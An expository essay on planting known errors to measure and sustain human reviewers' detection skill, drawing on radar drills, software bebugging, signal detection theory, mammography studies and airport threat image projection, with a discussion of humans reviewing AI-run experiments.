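# Planting Known Errors to Measure and Maintain Human Reviewers' Ability to Detect Them

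## Why organisations plant errors for people to find

Organisations that rely on people to catch errors sometimes plant errors of their own, to see how many those people catch and to keep them in practice. An early related method used simulated air attacks. In February 1952 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, put 28 college students in a replica of the air-defence centre at Tacoma, Washington, which they crewed until June. IBM machines computed the data for the attacks, and mock-up radar screens displayed them. RAND mainly wanted to study how a complex organisation behaves. But Marzocco (1956), in *The Story of SDD*, an internal history of the project, adds that new methods in the training phase appeared to lead to outstanding performance, and the Air Force became interested in training its own crews that way.

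Someone puts an error into a piece of work, records what it is and where it is, and watches whether the person who checks the work finds it. Such an error is called a planted error, or seed, and an error that nobody planted is called a natural error. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to find errors or threats in work, images or systems that they did not produce, such as a code inspector or a security officer at an X-ray screen. A drill is an organised exercise with planted errors or failures. Some organisations add seeds to real work instead of holding a separate session, which is called live seeding. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts stored pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

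Organisations plant errors so that they know which errors a reviewer should find. If a reviewer checks a hundred ordinary items and reports three errors, nobody can tell whether there were three or thirty. An organiser who planted twenty errors can count how many of them the reviewer caught.

Advocates of planting errors tend to claim both that it shows how good reviewers are and that it keeps them good. These claims need separate evidence, because a test can measure an ability without improving it, as an eye test does.

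### From radar crews to programmers

RAND repeated its experiment in early 1953 with a military crew, who worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the researchers periodically made the problems harder. Marzocco reports that the crew learned to handle situations they could not have handled without the training. However, he gives no figures for a crew without the training, and by 1956 RAND was running the programme under Air Force contracts, so his account is weak evidence that the exercises built skill.

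Moving the method into real radar stations took far more work than one might expect. The first contract gave RAND $1.2 million over fourteen months to install it in one air division, in southern California. Staff studied the division's radars, the terrain that hid aircraft from them and the distribution of real air traffic, then built a library of flight paths that they could combine into two-hour problems. A machine read each problem from 70-millimetre film and displayed the blips on the station's real screens. The first field test, in August 1954, showed that the equipment was unsuitable without changes. By 1956 every division in the programme received two new problems a month, which RAND's staff fitted to the division's training needs and to real conditions.

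By then the Air Force was building SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which large computers processed the radar data. It asked RAND to provide the same training for SAGE. *SAGE System*, an undated description of the software, lists a program that prepared simulated radar inputs for training missions and a simulator built permanently into the system for testing and on-the-job training.

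In these accounts, crews saw artificial aircraft during exercises. The programmer and writer Gerald Weinberg described something closer to live seeding in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from the early 1970s. He wrote about surveillance operators who watch a radar screen for eight hours, waiting for very rare events. He said performance tests had shown that operators needed some rate of artificial events to stay alert enough. Because the system controlled those events, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing. Weinberg doesn't name the system, but later accounts identify it as SAGE. Robert Martina, a SAGE test director, recalls in *Stories about SAGE* that his team mixed simulated inputs with live data, but they were testing the installations before handing them to the Air Force. Weinberg's account is therefore better evidence of artificial events during ordinary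 watches, though he gives no numbers.

Weinberg called his proposal for programmers "bebugging". A system would introduce random errors into a program under test, record their location and nature, and hide the record from the programmer. Weinberg wanted to counter overconfidence, because people who test their own code tend to expect it to work. The rate at which the programmer found the planted errors would give an estimate of the rate at which he was finding the unknown ones. Bebugging would also motivate him, because he would know that the program contained errors he had not made, and finding one need not hurt his pride. The index provided by the book's publisher, Dorset House, lists page 248 under "bebugging", "arousal", and both the training and the evaluation of programmers through introduced bugs. The main weakness, as Weinberg recognised, was that nobody could imitate a real bug as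 well as the radar engineers could imitate a real aircraft.

The emphasis later shifted to measurement. In a humorous list that Weinberg wrote in 1981 and republished as *The Art of Bugging* (2015), he described be-bugging as a way to measure how effective debugging is and to estimate how many unintentional bugs might remain. Harlan Mills of IBM had worked out a method for making such estimates in 1972. Weinberg also hoped that people would remember to remove the planted bugs. A seed that nobody removes and that goes on to affect real work is an escaped seed.

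### Four purposes that need different designs

Organisations plant errors to measure how well reviewers detect them, to keep reviewers alert, to train them, and to estimate how many natural errors remain. One set of planted errors will not serve all four purposes well.

To measure reviewers, an organiser needs to give each one enough planted errors for the detection rate to be reliable, and the errors should be similarly difficult if reviewers are to be compared. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, points out that successful error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. A score of 90% may therefore reflect a skilled reviewer or obvious errors. The organiser also has to withhold the answers until the end of the test, because reviewers learn from feedback, which changes the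 ability being measured.

The purpose of planting errors in training is to give feedback. The group that planned RAND's field programme asked that the entire team be told its results immediately. Trainees can know that they are in an exercise, and the instructor can choose the errors they handle worst, even if those errors rarely occur in real work. The resulting score is therefore a poor guide to performance on an ordinary working day.

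To keep reviewers alert, planted errors have to appear during the real shift, often enough that reviewers keep expecting to find something. The organiser needs a reliable way to remove the errors afterwards, but doesn't need to keep scores. Difficulty matters less than it does in a test, although very easy planted errors might keep reviewers alert only for very easy errors.

An estimate of the natural errors remaining in a program doesn't assess the programmer, so it doesn't matter who found which seed. The seeds do need to be as hard to find as the natural errors. If they are easier, the testers will find most of the seeds, conclude that they have found most of the natural errors too, and stop too early.

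A recent proposal shows how easily these purposes can be confused. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in the output of AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own). When the human overseer misses one, the employer can order a break, a rotation to other work, or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues regard missed canaries as direct evidence of degraded judgement, which seems too strong if it applies to a single miss. A reviewer who catches 80% of such errors when fully rested will still miss at least one in a set of ten about 89% of the time, so a rule that required a break after the first miss would apply to nearly everyone. The paper does acknowledge other dangers: this is workplace surveillance, employers could reuse the data for performance reviews, and a measure tends to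 lose its value once people aim for it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Counting the planted errors that a reviewer finds does not show how the reviewer judges sound work. Psychologists who study detection therefore sort every judgement into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Item contains an error** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

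The hit rate is the share of errors present that the reviewer reports, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The miss rate is the share the reviewer misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that the reviewer wrongly reports. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain an error, and it doesn't depend on who reviews them.

Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 200 experiments, 20 of which contain a planted error (a prevalence of 10%). Each reports 16 of the 20, a hit rate of 80%. Ana also reports 9 of the 180 sound experiments, while Ben reports 72. So 16 of Ana's 25 reports are correct, compared with 16 of Ben's 88. A drill that counted only the planted errors they found would rate them equally.

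Ana has the higher sensitivity, meaning she is better at telling flawed experiments from sound ones. Ben has a lower criterion, which is the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before reporting a flaw. He reaches an 80% hit rate by reporting flaws on weak evidence. A standard measure of sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted into positions on a normal curve. It is about 2.5 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben.

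A reviewer's criterion can change while her sensitivity stays the same. If Ana's manager warns her that missed errors will count against her, she may start flagging 15% of sound experiments instead of 5%. Under the same model, with her sensitivity unchanged, her hit rate would rise to about 93%. The drill would appear to have worked, even though Ana was no better at telling flawed experiments from sound ones. Studies that aim to show that planted errors maintain or improve detection therefore have to report false alarms as well as hits.

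In live work, the bottom row of the table is hard to fill in. When a reviewer reports a problem in an item with no planted error, somebody has to investigate whether it is a false alarm or a natural error that nobody knew about. Planting errors in live work also makes errors more common, which matters if people search differently when errors are rare.

### Automation and the loss of practice

Where natural errors are common, reviewers stay in practice by finding them. Planting errors makes most sense where natural ones are rare and missing one has serious consequences. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to produce jobs of this kind. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

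Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner after a long spell of monitoring. Yet operators need more skill than average when they take over, because something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Their knowledge fades too. People recall quickly what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget classroom teaching if they don't practise it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

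Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a log, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the plant installed it to decide faster and take more into account than they can. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

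She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. She preferred a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She opposed faking failures in the working system. Artificially raising the rate of signals was often suggested for vigilance problems, but she thought it would be a mistake to make the computer seem to fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She also mentions an experiment in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload.

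That objection applies much more strongly to live seeding than to training sessions, where the operator knows that the failures are artificial. It is also weaker for a reviewer whose job is to distrust the work. But even such a reviewer can come to overestimate how often a system fails, and then spend hours rechecking sound results.

Researchers who check experiments run by AI are increasingly in the same position as Bainbridge's operators. When an AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and drafts the result, the researcher does less of the hands-on work that teaches people to recognise a broken experiment. Errors also become rarer as the systems improve. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires.

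## Why reviewers miss rare errors, and whether more frequent ones help

In the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, people watched for events that could come and go while their attention drifted. Reviewers usually have an easier task, because they can spend as long as they like on each item and have to pass or reject it before they move on. But they still miss more errors when errors are rare.

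People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

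Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also mixed targets of different frequencies in a single experiment. People missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. General drowsiness can't explain that gap, because the same people were searching for all of them. They found plenty of targets but still missed about half of the rarest kind, which suggests that planting one kind of error does little to help reviewers find another.

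*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) found an even larger gap among people who played a baggage-screening game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed some of the rarest items because they had less chance to learn what they looked like. But Mitroff points out that real searches also involve very rare targets. Perhaps one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, and any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Errors in experiments may well be similar, with each kind almost never seen even though errors as a group are fairly common.

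### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

Someone who searches an X-ray image looks at one object after another and uses her criterion to decide whether each is a weapon. She also has to decide when to stop searching and pass the bag. Psychologists call this stopping point the quitting threshold.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) showed that prevalence affects both how readily people report a target (their criterion) and how long they search before answering that there is none. In one experiment, they varied how common targets were in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer that there was no target followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not. The criterion lagged a little behind the true prevalence. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, writes that the lag suggested people were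 relying on the last two or three dozen trials. Schneier (2010) reprinted the 2010 paper's abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* because of its implications for airports.

The two changes produce different misses. A reviewer who quits early never looks at the flawed part of the work. She might not open the file that loads the data, for example. A reviewer with a strict criterion reads the faulty line, finds it slightly odd and decides it is probably fine.

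A stricter criterion is often sensible when errors are rare. Ana, the reviewer in the earlier example, caught 80% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound experiments. If she flagged only 1% of sound experiments, with the same sensitivity, she would catch about 56% of errors. Suppose she reviews 1,000 experiments and ten of them contain an error. Under her old criterion, she finds eight errors and raises about 50 false alarms. Under the stricter one, she finds five or six errors and raises about ten false alarms. She misses two or three more errors but raises about 40 fewer false alarms, which is better overall if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful.

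According to signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report an error only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where *p* is the prevalence of flawed items. This ratio is 1 when half the items are flawed, and 99 when one in a hundred is. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should divide the ratio by *k*. So if prevalence is 1% and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is again 1, and the reviewer should be as ready to report an error as if half the items were flawed. The low-prevalence effect is a problem because people seem to adjust to how rare errors are even in jobs where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

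Not every miss fits this account. Some people may get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too fast, an explanation that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) accepts for some tasks. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, breaks might help as much as a higher rate of errors would.

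### Cancers slipped into real mammography work

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so the effect might disappear among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this by live seeding at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the screening workload under fictitious names and numbers. Half showed cancer, and half came from women who remained free of it for at least two more years. The original reader had missed some of the cancers, but the study's radiologist could see them in retrospect.

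Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. Each of the 100 planted cases went once to whichever radiologist picked it up, so each radiologist read only seven or eight. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was not a real patient. The cases were planted slowly, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the planting ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

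The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in real work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. They also flagged fewer of the cases without cancer in real work, 20% compared with 27% in the test session, although that difference could be chance. All six readers in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in real work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of these cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected to see some.

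The comparison has serious limits, most of which Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The test session and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the test session the radiologists knew they were in a study, and flagging a case had no consequences, whereas in the clinic it sends a woman for more tests. That alone could make them readier to flag in the test session. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which is reasonable but doesn't address the consequences of a false alarm. They also had to treat the whole practice as one observer in the clinic, because they couldn't control who read which cases. The six radiologists in the test session had done only 41% of the clinical readings, though the pattern was the same when the analysis included only those readings. Finally, 50 cases is a small sample, and 15 misses are, on their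 own, compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

A change in criterion may not explain the whole gap either. The published rates imply a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session. If the radiologists had kept the higher *d′* in the clinic and flagged 20% of sound cases because of a stricter criterion alone, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, but they missed 30%. They may have stopped searching early, something else about the clinic may have mattered, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only 50 cases of each kind.

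The result is useful to people who run drills, whatever caused it, because a test session rich in errors made these radiologists look much better than they were at work. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use planted cases to audit the quality of individuals' or groups' work. At the rate they used, each radiologist saw about four planted cancers in nine months, which is enough to assess a department but far too few to assess a person. The researchers were not trying to improve detection, and they kept the rate low to avoid changing how the radiologists searched.

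### Bursts of frequent targets

If rarity causes misses, an obvious remedy is to make targets more frequent. Wolfe and colleagues tested this and several other ideas in seven experiments in 2007. They had people search in pairs, made people answer more slowly, put several targets in one image, and mixed in common targets, hoping this would help people find the rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

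The failure of mixing in common targets matters most here because that method resembles the simplest kind of live seeding, in which an organiser adds easy, familiar errors and hopes reviewers will stay alert to everything else.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the successful method. People searched for guns and knives, which were rare, without being told whether their answers were right. In the middle of the task came a block in which half the images contained a target. After each answer in that block, the image stayed on the screen with any target circled in red, and a message told the person whether they had found it. When the targets became rare again, people missed fewer of them. The guns and knives in the block were different examples from those in the rest of the task, so the benefit extended to new examples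 of a familiar kind.

Wolfe and colleagues repeated the method with newly trained airport screeners in 2013. The screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in the first three sets, frequent in the fourth and scarce again in the fifth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an improvement in spotting danger that carried over to the last set. But the last set always came after the one with frequent threats, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute both the 2007 and 2013 results to a looser criterion that persisted after targets became scarce again.

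A burst would be of little use if its effect wore off in ten minutes. Wolfe's 2022 study is the best evidence on how long the effect lasts. Volunteers used a phone app to judge whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, with melanoma in either 20% or 50% of them, and volunteers got feedback either after every picture or not at all. They could do up to four blocks a day for six days. Wolfe discarded blocks in which people might have been guessing, which left 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks for measuring how the first block affected the second.

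After a block with feedback, people reported melanoma more readily in the next block if melanomas had been frequent, and less readily if they had been rare. These effects were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one, however common melanomas were. Sensitivity hardly changed in any of the pairs.

The shifts didn't fade over the second block, and they were no smaller when hours or a day had passed between blocks. Wolfe compares this to learning a fact, which people don't forget within hours. This is surprising because he had earlier found that people relied on the last few dozen trials, and it makes occasional practice sessions look more promising. However, the second block always used the same task in the same app. Wolfe says nobody knows whether a burst in training would change how people behave in the field, or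 whether one block would affect the rest of a day's work.

### Feedback and what it teaches

Feedback can make people miss even more targets when targets are rare. The evidence comes from a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and one with targets in about half the trials.

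They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Rare targets made people's criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large for psychology. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so the studies give no good evidence that prevalence changes sensitivity. The criterion moved more when the gap in prevalence between the two conditions was larger.

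When people received feedback after every trial, the shift in criterion was larger by about 0.97 (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues argue that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn that "no" is almost always the right answer. The estimate is imprecise, and its interval comes close to zero. But subtracting the full 0.97 from the average shift still leaves a large one, so the low-prevalence effect doesn't depend entirely on feedback.

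The figure of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find no effect. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the likelier explanation. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the original papers hadn't reported enough data. I would be surprised if either problem reversed the direction of the effect, but I have little confidence in its exact size.

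Both sets of results make sense if people learn from feedback how common targets are. After a burst with many targets, they expect many, and they keep expecting them in work without feedback. When they get feedback on every item in ordinary work, they learn to expect almost none. False feedback can also change how people respond. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a simulated mammography task, those people became too ready to report cancer. An organiser who reveals the answers only for planted errors therefore also teaches reviewers that errors are more common than they are. Bainbridge had much the same worry about faked failures.

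Without feedback, people can drift the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. A reviewer whose AI system has stopped making serious mistakes might similarly start to report trivial ones. Wolfe found only a small, statistically insignificant effect of this kind with skin lesions, and the effect seems to be weaker in search tasks than in simple classification.

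### Does planting errors improve sensitivity?

Becker and colleagues ran the laboratory experiments closest to live seeding. They scattered planted targets through the task, rather than presenting them in a single burst, and revealed each one after the person had answered. In the first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 25 of which contained a T, and 50 planted trials, all of which did. Scattered targets raised the hit rate on ordinary trials about as much as a burst did. However, the proportion of planted targets was high, at two for every natural one.

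False alarms stayed at around 2% or less, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted targets improved sensitivity without changing the criterion. But false alarms this rare are weak evidence that the criterion stayed the same. In a later experiment, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. A looser criterion could produce that rise while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.8%, which is easy to overlook.

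Their eye-tracking data are stronger evidence. People in the later experiment searched for a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. With planted targets, the share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. For roughly the first dozen glances, planting led people to favour objects that resembled the target they had seen planted most often. It didn't lead them to inspect more objects before giving up, or make them better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

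That is higher sensitivity in the statistical sense, since people found more targets without many more false alarms. But in an experiment where every planted target was of one kind, people found more natural targets only of that kind. This agrees with the mixed-target result from 2005 and is the strongest reason to plant a wide range of errors.

So planting errors can loosen reviewers' criterion if the errors are frequent enough and the reviewers find out about them. It may also direct their attention to the kinds of error planted. There is little evidence that it makes them better at judging whether something they are looking at is wrong. A looser criterion is still useful where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, but an organiser can also achieve this by changing instructions or incentives.

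### From images to code and experiments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who looked at pictures, often for a few seconds each. Reading code or checking an experiment differs from this task in ways that could weaken or strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

A person searching for a T knows what it looks like, but someone reviewing a machine-learning experiment is looking for anything that makes the result wrong, such as test data that leaked into the training set or a baseline that nobody tuned. These errors don't look alike, and noticing them takes reasoning about how the parts of the experiment fit together. If planted errors help mainly by directing people's attention to things that look similar, they may help even less here. But a reviewer who learns to check for leaked data has learned a procedure, which could uncover leaks that look nothing like the planted one. We can't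 tell from the picture experiments which of these possibilities is more accurate.

Code reviewers can also check a suspicion by running a test, printing a variable or repeating the experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). A false alarm then takes some time and usually ends with an answer, whereas a luggage screener has to stop a passenger and a radiologist has to recall a patient. A looser criterion therefore does less harm in code review. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that handling things matters. It reports that prevalence affects searches differently when people have to move objects to find the target than when they only look.

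Quitting early probably carries over from X-ray images to experiments, and may be worse there. An X-ray image has a few dozen objects, and a reviewer can glance at all of them. A codebase can have thousands of lines, so every reviewer stops before checking everything and has to choose what to skip. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 experiments has an obvious reason to skip more. Because experiments are larger, one can also contain several errors, and a reviewer may stop after finding the first.

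If people's expectations depend on roughly the last 30 items, a baggage screener's expectations can change within minutes, but a researcher who reviews five experiments a day needs six working days to get through 30. With planted errors in 2% of experiments, a run of 30 has about a 55% chance of containing none. At that rate, the organiser could still measure a team's hit rate by collecting results for long enough, but the planted errors would probably do very little to keep any one reviewer expecting errors.

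## Planting errors in live work at airport baggage checks

Airport screeners see far more items than someone who reviews experiments, so airports are a good place to find out what live seeding can do. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where the average screener looked at roughly 12,000 X-ray images of cabin baggage every six months. Threat image projection (TIP) software planted threats in only 2.9% of the images, but that still came to about 345 planted threats per screener.

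### How a projected threat works

At the airport in the study, screeners rotate between jobs and spend about 20 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine. Each screener logs in with a personal ID so that the system can record their answers separately. The software picks some bags at random and inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb at a random position in the image of the bag. The screener sees a single picture in which the threat appears to be among the passenger's belongings.

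If a screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it had projected a threat. If it had, the threat disappears and she has to examine the real image again, because she hasn't yet checked what the passenger packed. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If she doesn't respond to a projected threat within a set time, she gets a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The system then logs a hit or a miss under her ID. A projected threat is unlikely to become an escaped seed, because it exists only on the screen and the system reveals it whether or not the screener finds it.

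Airports usually project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images showing about 250 objects from four angles. At least 60% of the images were of bombs, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. According to a 2005 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, TIP started in the US in 1999 with about 200 images and had 2,400 by 2004. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening there, planned to add at least 50 a month. In the UK, the defence contractor QinetiQ manages the objects that companies use to make their libraries, and it reviews the finished images for the regulator, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

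Screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum TIP hit rate must take extra training and pass a test on interpreting X-ray images before they can return to screening. This requirement comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It is therefore very important to know whether a low score identifies a weak screener.

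### Can TIP identify weak screeners?

Buser and colleagues had four years of data from July 2015 onwards, covering 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners. They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. This measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. Psychologists usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person.

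In the first six months, a screener needed to see 93 projected threats for her score to reach a reliability of 0.7, and 159 for 0.8. In the last six months, she needed 189 for 0.7 and 324 for 0.8. About 82% of screeners saw fewer than 324 in that period, so their scores weren't reliable enough to justify sending any of them for retraining.

The scores became less informative about differences between screeners because they had risen. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose further. An excellent screener can score 15 or 20 points above an average of 80%, but at most five points above an average of 95%. Differences due to luck also shrink when hit rates are high, but at this airport the real differences between screeners shrank faster.

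Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. That would make it easier to tell screeners apart, but if the airport makes the images harder whenever scores rise, the average could stay flat even when screeners have improved a lot. To measure improvement as well, the airport would have to keep some images unchanged and use only those to compare one year with another.

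Luck is a more serious problem in the American system. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that managers had to check TIP results every month and send anyone below a target score for remedial training. At the European airport, a screener saw about 58 projected threats a month, and the study's figures imply that a score based on so few has a reliability of only about 0.4 to 0.6. If American screeners saw a similar number, some of them probably had to retrain because of bad luck.

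Even if scores are consistent, screeners who are good at finding projected threats might not be good at finding real ones. To check, Buser and colleagues used the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. They analysed nearly 1,200 tests with items hidden in bags, involving about 470 screeners, who found 79% of the items. The researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the test, the kind of item, the checkpoint and the type of machine.

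Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. For a typical screener, that would mean finding 85% of the items instead of 79%. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

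This is good evidence that TIP measures something useful, although it comes from one airport. It doesn't show that an airport can use TIP scores to predict who will fail a future test, because the scores came from the six months on either side of each covert test. TIP and the covert tests also count only hits, so a screener with a low criterion will do well on both even if her sensitivity is no higher than her colleagues'.

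### Planting whole bags to measure false alarms

Ordinary TIP can't measure false alarms properly. A screener who rejects a bag without a projected threat may be right to do so, because the bag may contain a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. The system at the airport in Buser's study recorded only the total number of rejected bags, so the researchers couldn't separate correct rejections from false alarms.

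Hofer and Schwaninger's study of 333 cabin-baggage screeners suggests that this is a serious gap. Individual screeners rejected anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags without projected threats. Some of those bags must have contained prohibited items, but it is very unlikely that one screener's bags were so much worse than another's over seven months. The screeners very probably had different criteria for rejecting a bag, so comparing their hit rates is misleading.

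Screeners of checked baggage often sit in a separate room and can't see the bags, so the system can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. Hofer and Schwaninger also studied 74 screeners who did this work. The library contained images of 64 bombs, each packed into eight bags of different difficulty, and images of the same bags without the bombs. Half the planted bags were harmless, so the researchers could count every alarm on those bags as false.

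Scores were also far more consistent for checked baggage than for cabin baggage. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on odd and even days. For checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. For cabin baggage, it was only 0.19 after one month and 0.33 after seven.

Whole bags were probably only part of the reason. The bombs in the checked-baggage library were also harder to find, while the cabin screeners found nearly everything, so their scores could not differ much. But whole bags remove a source of luck. In cabin baggage, the software might place a gun on an almost empty tray for one screener and under a laptop for another. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 16,000 projected threats and found that detection depended heavily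 on how recognisable the threat was from the angle shown and how much other objects covered it. With whole bags, the organiser can set both in advance.

Evans and colleagues used the same approach when they inserted complete mammograms into a hospital's workload. The approach works only if the reviewer cannot compare the planted item with the original. A cabin baggage screener can see the real bag go into the machine, so she would notice if a different one appeared on the screen.

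### Odd-looking threats and easy hiding places

Because the software places threats at random, some of the images look unrealistic. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from a European airport and judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay at an odd angle while everything around it was flat. Some images had no visible flaw but showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images of trays of loose belongings unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

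If screeners learned to look for these flaws, TIP would train and reward the wrong skill. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much the flaws helped. In the study, 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images, with and without the projected threats.

Threats at odd angles were easier to find. The researchers suggest that a tilted object catches the eye before the screener recognizes it. Threats that passed through other objects were not measurably easier to find, perhaps because a screener must find the object before noticing anything strange about it. About one image in six had a threat at an odd angle. The researchers estimated that correcting them all would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

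Easy bag images made a much bigger difference. When the researchers left out images with few objects or little clutter, the detection rate was about ten points lower. That could explain much of the gap between projected threats and real test objects, since someone smuggling a bomb will presumably choose a cluttered bag. Subtracting ten points from this airport's TIP hit rate of 88% gives 78%, close to the 79% of real items that screeners found in Buser and colleagues' covert tests. The match may be a coincidence, because the covert tests used different items. A covert test could also count as a miss if the screener correctly flagged the bag but the search that followed didn't find the item.

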